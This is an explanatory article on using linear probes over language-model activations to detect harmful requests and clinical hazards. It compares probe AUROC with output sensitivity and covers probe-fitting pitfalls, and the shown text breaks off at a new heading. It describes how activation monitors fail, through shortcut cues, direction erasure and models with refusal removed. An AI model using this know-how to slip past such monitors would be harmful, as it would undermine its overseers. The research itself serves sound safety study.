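# Linear probes as a measure of hazard knowledge in language models, and why probe AUROC can differ from output sensitivity

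## Linear probes and what "hazard knowledge" means

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a neural network's internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way from input to output, without changing the network. Researchers use probes to test whether the activations carry information about a property of the input, such as a word's part of speech, a statement's truth or, in safety research, the presence of a danger. Sometimes a probe does far better than the model's own answers. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested a model on clinical triage (deciding which patients need urgent attention). A probe separated hazardous from harmless cases with an AUROC, a ranking score explained below, of 98.2%, while the model's answers caught 45.1% of the hazards.

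Basu and colleagues call this a knowledge-action gap between "what the model knows and what it does". Whether that description is right depends on what the two percentages measure and on what "knows" means for a model whose internal state is a list of numbers.

### From text to activations and back

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Nearly all current models are transformers, and Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe how one turns tokens into a prediction. The model first swaps each token for a vector, a long list of numbers. That vector then passes through a stack of layers, and each layer changes it by addition. An attention block gathers information from the vectors of the current and earlier tokens and adds the result. A feed-forward block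 then computes something from the updated vector alone and adds that too. For one token at layer $l$:

$$x_l = x_{l-1} + \text{attention}_l + \text{feedforward}_l$$

The running vector is the residual stream, and its value for one token at one layer is an activation. (Many papers write "representation" or "hidden state" for the same thing.)

A model's readout is the step from its final activation to output tokens. After the last layer, the model multiplies the final activation by a table of learned weights, the unembedding matrix, to get a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts these logits to probabilities, and the model picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) explains that the prediction comes from the activation at the last position because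 each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so only the last has access to the whole input.

Basu and colleagues probed Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, which has 28 layers, activations of 3,584 numbers and a vocabulary of 152,064 tokens. The model's readout therefore computes 152,064 weighted sums of the same 3,584 numbers.

### What a probe computes

A linear probe adds one more weighted sum, with weights that the researcher chooses. Write $h$ for an activation (or for an average of the activations at several tokens), $w$ for a list of weights of the same length and $b$ for a constant. The probe's estimate that the input is hazardous is

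$$P(\text{hazard} \mid h) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The sigmoid function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. For example, it maps a sum of 0 to 0.5, a sum of 2 to about 0.88, and a sum of −2 to about 0.12. To fit the probe, researchers run the model on inputs that people have labelled hazardous or harmless and store the activations. They then adjust $w$ and $b$ until the estimates match the labels as closely as possible, without changing the model itself.

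So the probe and the readout do the same kind of arithmetic on the same kind of vector. But the model's developers trained the unembedding matrix to predict the next token, while the researcher trains $w$ to predict one label.

The name "probe" goes back to *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016), which studied image classifiers and compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a critical review of the method, traces the idea slightly further back, to researchers who trained classifiers on word vectors in 2015 to predict grammatical and semantic properties. Alain and Bengio's contribution was to put a probe at every layer and measure how the error changed with depth. On ResNet-50, a deep image classifier, probes misclassified 99% of test images from the raw pixels, 94% after the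 first block of layers and 31% after the last.

That improvement occurs because the layers rearrange information about the picture until a weighted sum can extract it. A layer can only transform what it receives, so it cannot add information about the picture that earlier layers lacked. Alain and Bengio illustrate this by comparing a photograph of a lion with the same file printed as hexadecimal digits. Both contain the lion, but a person can recognize it quickly only in the photograph. A linear probe therefore measures how easily a property can be recovered, and a poor score does not show that the property is missing.

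### Three ways to score a detector

Suppose a probe scores ten patient messages. The four hazardous ones get 0.90, 0.80, 0.45 and 0.35, and the six harmless ones get 0.40, 0.30, 0.20, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05. The clinic flags any message that scores above 0.5.

- Sensitivity is the share of hazardous cases that the detector flags at a given threshold: here two of four, or 50%.
- Specificity is the share of harmless cases that it correctly leaves unflagged at that threshold: here six of six, or 100%.
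- AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen hazardous case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one: here 23 of the 24 possible pairs are in the right order, or 96%.

AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, so the same ten scores can give an AUROC of 96% and a sensitivity of 50% at a particular threshold. The 45.1% in the triage experiment is an output sensitivity, the share of hazardous cases that the model flagged in its written answers.

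### Recognising a hazard and knowing how to cause one

The phrase "hazard knowledge" covers two abilities that have little to do with each other.

The triage probe concerns hazard recognition, the ability to tell that an input describes something dangerous. The hazards a physician wrote for the experiment fall into 18 categories, including drug interactions, anaphylaxis, overdoses in children and privacy concerns. The probe only had to predict the physicians' yes-or-no label.

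Hazardous technical knowledge is information that could help someone cause serious harm, such as what makes a virus virulent. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) measures it with 4,157 public multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. Publishing the dangerous material itself would have helped attackers, so the experts who wrote the questions tested knowledge that is a precursor to it, closely related to it or a component of it. The score is the share of questions for which the model picks the right option out of four, so it depends only on the model's outputs and doesn't require a probe.

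A baking example shows why evidence for one ability is not evidence for the other. Suppose a professional baker labels 400 messages from home bakers by whether the loaf will fail, and a probe learns to predict those labels almost perfectly. The model's activations then differ between messages about loaves that will fail and messages about loaves that won't. Perhaps the model represents something about fermentation, or perhaps people with failing dough tend to write "sticky" and "collapsed". Either way, the probe's score does not show that the model can state how long a rye dough should rise at 24 degrees. Conversely, a model that gets full marks on a baking exam may still respond to a message about dough left out overnight in August with encouragement instead of a warning.

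A probe of this kind predicts a yes-or-no label, which holds at most one bit of information per case, as Alain and Bengio point out for a lion detector. A recipe contains many more bits, so a probe AUROC of 98.2% on triage cases is no evidence that the model could help a poisoner. A high WMDP score would also not show that the model would notice a poisoning.

### Four things "the model knows" can mean

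The word "knows" also needs a definition. *Defining Knowledge* (2024) describes its use in language-model research as somewhat haphazard. Under one influential definition, a model knows a fact if it correctly completes a sentence such as "The capital of Germany is". But a model can complete equivalent sentences in contradictory ways, which leaves it unclear whether the model knew the fact or only the wording. When applied to a hazard, "the model knows" can mean any of four things, each of which needs its own test. The sections below discuss them in turn.

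1. The hazard is decodable: a probe can recover it from the activations.
2. The model's own readout carries it: the logits of the possible answers differ between hazardous and harmless inputs.
3. The model's computation uses it: altering that information inside the model would alter the answer.
4. A person could obtain the knowledge from the model and act on it.

Decodability is the only one of these that a probe's score establishes directly. Some researchers call it knowledge. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) say that a model knows a property at some layer to the degree that a linear observer can predict the property from the activation there, and that it expresses the property to the degree that one can predict it from the answer. They gave a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, 1,200 proposed conclusions to check against logical premises, half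 of them valid. The model answered YES to every one, while a probe, tested on logical structures absent from its training, separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.96. By their definition, the model had nearly complete knowledge of validity but did not express it at all. The definition is clear and measurable, but it gives the model generous credit, since people supplied the labels and the fitting procedure found the probe's weights.

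The same experiment shows a readout carrying information that the answers hide. Villuri and colleagues took the logit for YES and subtracted the logit for NO. This logit margin needs no probe and no training, and it ranked valid conclusions above invalid ones with an AUROC of 0.89. It also came out in favour of YES on every trial, so the ranking never reached the answer. The margin is itself a weighted sum of the final activation:

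$$m = (u_{\text{YES}} - u_{\text{NO}}) \cdot h$$

where each $u$ is the list of unembedding weights for one token. A linear probe could always copy those weights, so anything that the margin separates is decodable as well. The converse fails, because a property can lie along a direction that the readout weights barely touch.

How much decodable information reaches the output varies from task to task. In *Encoded but Not Decoded*, Lu, Wang and Huang (2026) tested models on sentences like "John promised Mary to leave", where the person leaving is John although Mary is the nearer noun. The instruction-tuned version of Qwen3-0.6B chose the right person 25% of the time, which is worse than guessing. When the researchers applied the model's unembedding matrix to its activations layer by layer, the right name scored higher in 67% of cases, and a linear probe reached 90%. The benchmark has only 48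 sentences, and reporting the best layer for the unembedding matrix and for the probe inflates both scores, but the same ordering, with a couple of ties, held in the overall results of all seven models they tested. On a geometry task, *Decodable but Not Actionable* (2026) reports that correcting for a model's general preference for certain answer words narrowed the gap between probe and output without closing it. A misplaced preference for YES is therefore only one of the reasons a decodable property can fail to show up in the output.

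Showing that a model uses hazard information is harder than showing that the information is decodable or separated by a good margin. The researcher trains the probe separately from the model, and this procedure doesn't examine how the model gets from activations to an answer. Belinkov calls this disconnect a main limitation of probing and cites an experiment in which Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy trained models on data where every example had the same value of some linguistic property, so that a model gained nothing by tracking it. Probes could still learn to predict the property from those models' activations. Similarly, a clinical hazard might be decodable even if the model doesn't use it, because a message that mentions pregnancy and ibuprofen leaves traces of both words in the activations.

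Comparing the probe's score with the model's output also doesn't show whether the model uses the property. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) notes that neither measurement alone identifies the model's natural route from information to action. Showing use requires an intervention. Researchers can add a vector to the activations during generation (steering), or remove directions from the activations until no linear probe can decode the property (erasure), and then check whether the answers change. A model could also use a property that a linear probe can't decode, because the activations encode it in a nonlinear form that no weighted sum can recover.

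The claim about a person obtaining and acting on the knowledge concerns people as much as models. *Are language models rational?* (2024) distinguishes a model knowing about the world from us learning about the world by consulting the model. Readers learn things from a dictionary, though it seems doubtful that the dictionary knows them. For hazardous technical knowledge, the claim about people matters most, because an attacker wants the content whether or not the model can be said to know it. The attacker must still be able to use that content. Li and colleagues caution that a model with a high WMDP score may lack the reasoning needed to combine its facts into the sequence of steps that a weapon requires. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of its own model, adds that WMDP's 408 chemistry questions are a forced-choice test, which does not assess whether a model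 would give hazardous help in conversation.

In hazard recognition, a nurse or a care coordinator has to obtain the knowledge and act on it. They see the model's written answer by default, but learn what a probe can decode only if someone with access to the activations has built an alarm around the probe and picked a threshold.

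## Fitting a hazard probe and checking what it reads

Choices at every step of fitting a hazard probe, from the labelled cases to the final weights, change its score. Some raise it even when the activations contain nothing useful about hazards. A high score can also come from something that merely accompanies the hazard, such as a punctuation mark.

### Cases, layer and tokens

Many probes for harmful requests are trained on the same two public datasets. AdvBench has 520 harmful instructions, and Alpaca has everyday ones, such as "Give three tips for staying healthy". *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) is a typical example, which uses 300 prompts from each and fits a probe at every layer. It concludes only that the model keeps these two sets of inputs distinguishable, which is about as much as such a comparison can support.

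The researcher then picks a layer. A model with 28 layers produces 28 activations for every token, so researchers usually fit a probe at each layer and keep one.

A prompt of 20 tokens also has 20 activations at each layer, while the probe needs one vector. Researchers take the last token's activation, average over tokens, or take the maximum of each coordinate. For a prompt of $T$ tokens, where $h_{t,d}$ is coordinate $d$ of the activation at token $t$:

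$$h^{\text{last}}_d = h_{T,d}, \qquad h^{\text{mean}}_d = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} h_{t,d}, \qquad h^{\text{max}}_d = \max_t h_{t,d}$$

The last token's activation can include information from the whole prompt, but it is also used to predict the next token. Averaging activations across tokens dilutes the signal from one dangerous phrase in a long message. Taking the maximum of each coordinate preserves that signal, but a single alarming word can set many coordinates at once, and the resulting vector may not resemble any actual token's activation.

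*On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (Rizwan, Haider and colleagues, 2026) compared activations averaged across tokens with last-token activations. Each test used a sentence, a paraphrase of it, and a distractor that used most of the same words but meant something else. Averaged activations were generally more likely to place the paraphrase closer to the original sentence than the distractor was, with a clear advantage on one of the two datasets. But shared wording caused errors at every depth of the models with both methods.

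### Two ways to find the weights

The simplest method subtracts one average from another. If $\mu_{\text{hazard}}$ is the mean activation of the hazardous cases and $\mu_{\text{harmless}}$ that of the harmless ones, the weights are

$$w = \frac{\mu_{\text{hazard}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}}{\lVert \mu_{\text{hazard}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}} \rVert}$$

This vector points from the harmless cloud of cases to the hazardous one. It takes no account of how widely the cases scatter within each cloud. Logistic regression, the method behind the sigmoid formula above, does: it can reduce the weight of a coordinate that swings widely for unrelated reasons. It looks for the $w$ and $b$ that minimise

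$$\sum_i -\log P(y_i \mid h_i) + \frac{1}{2C}\lVert w \rVert^2$$

where $y_i$ is the label of case $i$. The sum penalises confident mistakes, and the last term penalises large weights. That penalty is called regularisation, and a smaller $C$ makes it stronger. Researchers usually standardise each coordinate first, subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, because otherwise a coordinate could dominate just by having large values.

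The penalty matters because activations have far more coordinates than researchers have cases. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes on 450 prompts, using activations with 3,584 to 5,120 coordinates.

If three dots on a sheet of paper are not in a line, a straight line can separate the red ones from the blue ones however they are coloured. With four dots at the corners of a square this can fail, because no straight line separates one diagonal pair from the other. In $d$ dimensions, a hyperplane (the equivalent of the straight line) can separate any two-colouring of $d+1$ points, provided they don't all lie on one hyperplane. So a linear probe with 3,584 coordinates can separate 450 prompts perfectly by hazard, and it could separate them just as perfectly if the labels were assigned by coin flips. We should therefore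 expect a perfect score on the training prompts whether or not the activations carry information about the hazard.

The researcher can tell the two situations apart only by testing the probe on unseen cases. In five-fold cross-validation, the researcher splits the cases into five parts, fits the probe on four, scores it on the fifth, and repeats this until each part has been the test set. The standardisation also has to be fitted on the training parts alone.

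### Choosing the best layer on the test cases

Fitting a probe at every layer and reporting the best test score inflates the AUROC, even with cross-validation. Suppose all 28 layers of a model have a true AUROC of 0.80, and the test set is small enough that each measurement has a standard error of about 0.03. If the errors were independent, the best of the 28 scores would be near 0.86 on average. Neighbouring layers share most of their errors, so the real inflation is smaller, but trying several pooling rules and values of $C$ increases it.

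The remedy is nested selection, in which the researcher makes every choice inside the training cases and uses the test cases once. *Agent Safety From Within* (2026), which probes for unsafe behaviour by AI agents, picks the layer and the regularisation on folds within the training pool, refits the probe on the whole pool and then scores the test split once. Tsatsos divided his prompts into eight groups and held out each in turn, choosing the layer by cross-validation among the other seven. The chosen layer varied considerably between rounds, from 12 to 23 in the 32-layer Llama-3.1-8B, so the exact layer at which a hazard probe peaks is not very informative.

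### Twelve models and more than one hazard direction

With these precautions, harmful requests are still very easy to separate from ordinary ones. In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, Llorente-Saguer (2026) tested 12 small models, with 0.5 to 1.3 billion parameters: a base model, an instruction-tuned version and an "abliterated" version, with the tendency to refuse removed, from each of four families. He fitted each direction on 100 AdvBench and 100 Alpaca prompts, chose the layer on 100 others, and tested on prompts outside both sets.

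The best method tunes the weights to score harmful prompts above harmless ones. Its mean AUROC across the 12 models was 0.982, and the lowest was 0.970. A plain difference of means reached a mean of 0.975 and stopped improving after 50 examples per class. The gap between the methods was wider at a threshold that flagged only 1% of harmless prompts, where the tuned direction caught 80% of harmful prompts and the difference of means caught 71%.

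The directions also worked on two sets of harmful requests that were not used to fit them. Against Alpaca prompts, the mean AUROC was 0.961 for HarmBench and 0.962 for JailbreakBench. The AUROCs of abliterated models were within 0.003 of those of their instruction-tuned counterparts. A model can evidently stop refusing harmful requests while its activations separate them from harmless ones as well as before.

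Llorente-Saguer then changed only the pooling. In the four instruction-tuned models, he wrapped each prompt in the usual chat formatting, took activations from the same layer, and fitted one direction on the maximum over the prompt's tokens and another on the last token before the answer. The two directions were 73° apart on average, where 0° would mean they were identical and 90° that they were unrelated.

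He also removed the last-token direction from the activations, by subtracting each activation's component along it, and fitted new probes. This lowered AUROC by between 0.19 and 0.40 on last-token activations, but by at most 0.010 on maximum-pooled activations of the raw prompts. Deleting a hazard direction found with one pooling rule may therefore have little effect on a probe that uses another.

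The two directions are still related. Each separated harmful from harmless prompts under the other's pooling, with AUROCs between 0.91 and 0.996. They may differ because the last token before an answer also carries the model's preparation to refuse, since other researchers find the refusal direction with the same construction. Llorente-Saguer leaves open whether the two directions reflect one feature or two. His measurements show that a fitted direction is specific to a layer, pooling rule and prompt format, but they provide no evidence that the model uses that direction in its computation.

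Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025), in *Death by a Thousand Directions*, seem at first to disagree with Llorente-Saguer about how concentrated the signal is. They trained separate probes for 55 kinds of harm, such as employment scams and data theft, each on 10 harmful prompts and 10 prompts from Alpaca. When they removed a probe's direction and trained a new probe, it still did well. When Llorente-Saguer removed a direction from maximum-pooled activations and refitted a probe on the same kind of activations, mean AUROC fell to 0.598.

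Much of the disagreement probably comes from what each of them removed. Llorente-Saguer removed the difference between the class means, which leaves a linear probe little to separate the classes by. Shah and colleagues removed the direction given by a trained probe's weights. That direction rarely matches the difference in means exactly, so the means still differ and a second probe can separate the classes.

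Directions also change when developers train a model further. Tsatsos applied probes fitted on four base models, unchanged, to two successors of each, an instruction-tuned model and a "distilled" model trained on a stronger model's written reasoning. The direction between the average safe and unsafe activations had turned by 17° to 35°, but the probes' AUROC on XSTest prompts, described below, rose or fell by no more than 0.027. A probe's score depends only on the part of an activation that lies along the probe's weights, so changes to the rest of the activation don't affect it.

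Tsatsos built 38 other directions from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt begins with "How", and distillation rotated them by similar amounts. Llorente-Saguer found that reusing the base model's probe on the tuned model worked less well in one family, Gemma-3. Instruction tuning rotated the direction by 73° there, and the base model's probe scored 0.922 on the tuned model, while a new probe fitted to the tuned model scored 0.979.

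### What else differs between the two piles

A probe learns whatever separates the cases labelled hazardous from the rest. When the two groups come from different collections, they differ in many ways besides the hazard.

In Llorente-Saguer's data, every AdvBench prompt ended with a full stop, and almost no Alpaca prompt did. A classifier that checked only for final punctuation reached an AUROC above 0.99, higher than his probes' 0.982. He had removed the punctuation before fitting any probes. If he had left it in, a probe could have scored almost perfectly by detecting full stops instead of harmful intent.

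Other cues that a probe can use are harder to spot. The hazardous set might contain more messages about particular drugs, or come from one physician who writes in clipped sentences. Shah and colleagues looked for the words that their probes scored highest in a separate collection of text. For employment scams, these included "culprit" and "website", which seem reasonable, but also "say", "top" and "high". For weapons, the top ten included "terrorism", "the" and "Halifax". The probes' test accuracy had averaged about 0.90, but it averaged 0.65 at best on new collections, with HarmBench as the harmful set and school maths problems as the harmless one.

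*False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) examined this failure most directly. The study trained probes on seven models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, using prompts from Alpaca and one harmful collection. Accuracy exceeded 98% on held-out prompts from the same collections, but ranged from 0% to 43% on AdvBench and HarmBench, which the probes had not seen.

AdvBench and HarmBench contain only harmful prompts, so "accuracy" here is sensitivity at the threshold the probe learned from other data. A probe that flags 1% of HarmBench could still rank most of HarmBench above most harmless prompts, and Llorente-Saguer's AUROC of 0.961 on the same collection suggests that some probes do. His training data also included AdvBench, though, whose direct instructions may resemble HarmBench's more closely than the questions in Wang's training data do. The drop in accuracy shows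 that the learned threshold doesn't transfer to these datasets, but it doesn't show how well the probe still ranks harmful prompts above harmless ones.

Wang and colleagues then tested more directly what the probes had learned. They had GPT-4o make harmful prompts harmless while keeping the grammar and length the same, for example by changing "How to make a bomb" to "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged between 63% and 92% of these harmless prompts. When GPT-4o paraphrased the same harmless content in a different style, the probes flagged at most about 17%.

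Some of the rewritten prompts were odd. The instructions to GPT-4o suggested changing "launder money" to "lauder clothes", and a probe fitted on fluent English might respond unpredictably to that. Even so, rephrasing alone eliminated most of the false alarms, so the original phrasing must have caused them.

### Random labels

Researchers have several checks for such shortcuts, and each excludes a different one. The best known comes from Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, who studied grammar. A probe that labels "walk" as a verb may have found grammatical information in the activation, or may simply have memorised that this word gets this label. So they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label, relabelled the text accordingly, and trained a second probe on the nonsense. Selectivity is the difference between the two scores:

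$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on real labels} - \text{accuracy on random labels}$$

Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than small neural networks of similar accuracy at labelling parts of speech, which is a reason to be wary of larger probes. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) reports F1 scores (a combination of sensitivity and the share of flags that are correct) of 83% to 99% for harmful content, and concludes that the information is linearly separable. But its probes had 12.6 million parameters, compared with 4,097 for a linear probe on one activation of the same model, Llama-3.1-8B.

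Whole prompts rarely repeat the way words do, so a hazard probe needs a different version of the control. The simplest version shuffles the labels among the cases and refits the probe, as *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) did ten times for a probe about which countries share a border. On unseen cases, a hazard probe fitted to shuffled labels should average an AUROC of 0.5. If the researcher repeats the whole procedure with shuffled labels, including the choice of layer, and gets an average of 0.58, the procedure itself adds 0.08.

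Shuffling labels within groups gives a stricter control. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) fits probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning lead to success when the researchers patch them in elsewhere. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. The control therefore shuffles labels only among activations at the same position. The real probes' AUROC was higher than the control's by an average of 0.28 and 0.26 in the two models tested. A researcher could test a triage probe the same way by shuffling labels only among messages about the same drug.

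*Probing via Prompting* (2022) criticizes control tasks. It describes a method that scored 74% on random word labels, which made it the least selective method in the comparison by Hewitt and Liang's measure, although other tests had pointed to the opposite. Activations contain the identity of the word, and a probe can use that to look up any label, random or not. This undermines the control's assumption that only the probe can supply the random labels.

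Shuffled labels can reveal memorisation and procedures that inflate the score, but not a shortcut that correlates with the real hazard label. A probe that detects the full stops would score above 0.99 on the real labels and about 0.5 on shuffled ones, so its selectivity would be excellent. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, is therefore too generous in taking high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode the target property.

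### Baselines that see only the words

To check whether a probe relies on telltale words, a researcher can fit the same kind of classifier on the text alone. A bag-of-words baseline represents each prompt by its word counts, ignoring word order and using no language model. If this baseline matches the probe, the probe's score gives no evidence that the activations contain information beyond vocabulary. Wang and colleagues used a simple version based on single words, pairs and triples. With single words and pairs, it reached accuracies of 84% to 100%, mostly above 95%, on the collections where their probes had looked nearly perfect.

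If the probe ties with the word-based detector, we can't use this dataset to distinguish them. The probe may not rely on the same words, though, because two detectors can be right for different reasons.

Two further baselines use activations from inside the network. One is a probe at the earliest layer, where little information has moved between tokens. Rizwan and colleagues trained linear probes to recover which word an activation came from, and the probes worked best in the earliest layers and worst around the middle. A high score at the first layer therefore suggests that individual words carry much of the signal, which makes the earliest-layer score important for the triage study discussed below. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, first-layer probes reached 94% to 98% accuracy on familiar collections, compared with more than 99% for the last layer.

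The other baseline is a copy of the network with random, untrained weights. This network still turns each word into a distinct vector, so a probe can recover a good deal about the input from it. If a probe scores higher on the trained model, the difference must come from training. Neither baseline rules out topic or style as an explanation, since a trained model represents both better than an untrained one does.

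### Held-out categories and matched pairs

A random split puts nearly identical examples in both the training and test sets. If 20 messages describe ibuprofen in pregnancy, some will end up in each set, and the probe can succeed by recognising ibuprofen. Holding out whole categories for testing prevents this. *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses* (2026) tests probes on types of software weakness absent from their training. The probe scored the vulnerable version of a function above its repaired version in 61% to 67% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Tests of probes on biological sequences likewise need to hold out whole groups of evolutionarily related sequences.

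That comparison also used matched pairs, two cases as alike as possible except for the hazard. XSTest, a collection of 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts, applies the idea to harmful requests. It pairs "How can I kill a Python process?" with "How can I kill a person?" The alarming words occur in both classes, so detecting keywords does little to separate them.

Tsatsos trained his probes on XSTest and tested them on types of prompt that were not in the training data. His best text-only classifier, which used sequences of three to five characters, reached an AUROC of 0.728. The probes reached 0.878 to 0.931 and beat the text classifier in every test group for all four models, so the activations contained information that the text classifier did not capture.

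He then tested the same classifiers on prompts from a different source, OR-Bench, which has 655 toxic prompts and 1,319 that sound harmful but that the benchmark's moderation judged safe. The text classifier scored 0.640 on this set. The table's last column gives the share of the prompts judged safe that each probe flagged at its default threshold, an estimated probability of 0.5.

| Base model | Probe AUROC, XSTest | Probe AUROC, OR-Bench | Harmless but alarming prompts flagged |
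|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.747 | 29% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.669 | 35% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.702 | 42% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.840 | 29% |

The probes' lead over the text baseline shrank to between 0.03 and 0.20, and for Llama the two uncertainty ranges overlapped. The probes flagged only 0% to 3% of ordinary Alpaca instructions, but 59% to 81% of the toxic prompts. They responded partly to harm and partly to wording that sounds harmful. Tsatsos notes that the labels come from OR-Bench's moderation rather than an independent judgement of harm, so some of the prompts labelled harmless may deserve a flag.

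Schwarz (2026), in *The Entanglement Wall*, matched the pairs even more closely. The two prompts in each pair share a topic and a similar form of request, but one asks for help with a harmful action and the other for help with legitimate work, such as analysing malware during an authorised investigation. Schwarz adapted Llorente-Saguer's difference of means, fitted it on 100 AdvBench and 100 Alpaca prompts, and applied it to five models. AUROC ranged from 0.996 to 0.999 on the usual kind of test, with AdvBench against the safe half of XSTest, but from 0.701 to 0.860 on the main set of 70 pairs.

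Text-only classifiers also did worse, so the drop isn't specific to activations. When Schwarz trained on labels from the matched pairs, the distinction became recoverable in all three models he tried. The activations already contained this distinction, but AdvBench and Alpaca differ in many other ways that are easier to detect, so a probe trained on them could separate them without using it.

Matched pairs are the strictest of these checks and take the most work to build. Schwarz used language models to draft candidates and then reviewed every pair by hand. Even a good pair must differ in some words, because identical prompts would have identical activations. A text-only baseline is therefore still worth running.

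### Usable information

All these comparisons depend on what it means for activations to "contain" a hazard. Ordinary information theory gives an unhelpful answer because it measures how much an observer with unlimited computing power could learn. Such an observer could learn everything from the original text, so there would be no reason to probe any layer.

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu et al., 2020) proposes a measure of information that depends on the observer. For example, an encrypted message about an opponent's plans holds full information about them in the classical sense, but someone without the key can use none of it. Decrypting the message makes all of that information usable without adding any.

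To apply the idea, the researcher first fixes a family of allowed predictors, $\mathcal{V}$. For a linear probe, this family contains every weighted sum passed through a sigmoid. The usable information, or V-information, that an activation $h$ carries about a label $y$ is

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(h \to y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(y) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(y \mid h)$$

Here $H_{\mathcal{V}}(y)$ is the average surprise, in bits, of the best predictor in the family without the activation as input, and $H_{\mathcal{V}}(y \mid h)$ is the same quantity with it. Suppose half the cases are hazardous. Without the activation, the best prediction is a 50% probability of hazard for every case, and the average surprise is 1 bit. If a probe gives the correct label a probability of 90% on every unseen case, the surprise falls to $-\log_2 0.9$, or about 0.15 bits. The activation then carries about 0.85 bits about the hazard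 that a predictor limited to weighted sums can use.

The measure quantifies the difference between Alain and Bengio's lion photograph and its hexadecimal printout. It also explains why the probe's simplicity matters, since a large enough probe could do the decrypting itself. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that when a property is encoded in a highly nonlinear form, the total information can be high while the usable part is low. The same framework can also measure the usable information beyond what another variable provides. When that variable is the prompt's word counts, this is the quantity a text-only baseline is meant to estimate. Subtracting one AUROC from another, as Tsatsos did, gives a rough substitute.

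A probe can also extract less usable information than the model's own readout, because usable information depends on the observer. Wang and colleagues directly asked one model from each of the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families whether prompts were safe. The models answered correctly for 96.5% to 100% of the prompts in each collection, including AdvBench and HarmBench, where probes on the same models had flagged fewer than half. The answers outscored the probes by a wider margin than the probe had outscored the answers in the triage experiment.

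## What AUROC measures and how it differs from sensitivity

Wang and colleagues scored both their probes and the models' answers by the share of prompts each got right. The triage experiment used AUROC for the probe and sensitivity for the answers. A single detector can have a very different AUROC and sensitivity, so a difference between the probe's AUROC and the answers' sensitivity doesn't show that one is a better detector than the other.

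### AUROC as a ranking probability

Lowering a detector's threshold catches more hazards but also raises the false-positive rate, the share of harmless cases that the detector flags (1 minus specificity). The ROC curve plots sensitivity against the false-positive rate at every threshold, and AUROC is the area under it.

In the example of ten patient messages, the four hazardous ones score 0.90, 0.80, 0.45 and 0.35, and the six harmless ones score 0.40 or lower. As the clinic lowers its threshold from 1, the curve climbs to a sensitivity of 75% without a false alarm. The harmless message at 0.40 then moves the curve one-sixth of the way to the right. The last hazardous message raises sensitivity to 100%, where it stays as the threshold passes the other five harmless messages. The area under the curve is $\tfrac{1}{6}\times 0.75+\tfrac{5}{6}\times 1 = \tfrac{23}{24}$, or about 96%, which matches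 the share of correctly ordered pairs we counted earlier.

The two methods agree because each step to the right belongs to one harmless case, and the height of the curve there is the share of hazardous cases that outscore it. Averaging the heights gives the share of all pairs in the right order. In general, if $v$ is the false-positive rate and $S$ a score,

$$\text{AUROC} = \int_0^1 \text{sensitivity}(v)\,dv = P(S_{\text{hazard}} > S_{\text{harmless}})$$

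with ties counting as half. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, explained this equivalence to radiologists, and stressed that it holds whatever the shape of the score distributions.

They illustrated it with one reader who rated 109 CT scans, 51 of them abnormal, on a five-point scale. The AUROC was 0.893. It doesn't depend on which ratings count as a flag, but the reader's sensitivity and false-positive rate do, and we can compute both from the same data. Counting only "definitely abnormal" as a flag gives 65% sensitivity and a 3% false-positive rate. Adding "probably abnormal" gives 86% and 22%, and adding "questionable" as well gives 90% and 33%.

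The integral also shows that AUROC is the average sensitivity over all false-positive rates, weighted equally. *Measuring classifier performance* (Hand, 2009) discusses this interpretation. Half the weight goes to false-positive rates above 50%, where a clinic would get alerts for most of its harmless messages. If two ROC curves cross, the detector with the higher AUROC can therefore be worse at almost every threshold anyone would use.

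Hand's main objection is that AUROC weighs missed hazards against false alarms differently for different detectors. If a clinic decides how much worse a missed hazard is than a false alarm, that ratio determines the threshold with the lowest expected loss for any given detector. Hand shows that AUROC is equivalent to averaging this loss over many such ratios, with weights that depend on the detector's own scores. Comparing two detectors by AUROC therefore means using different assumptions for each about how bad a missed anaphylaxis is, although this depends on the patient and the clinic. Hand proposes the H measure, which applies the same weights to every detector.

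Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri, in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*, defend AUROC against this criticism. The dispute is over whether AUROC sensibly summarizes losses across thresholds. Neither side disputes that it measures ranking, so a researcher who only wants to know whether activations separate two groups can still use it.

### Shifting every score

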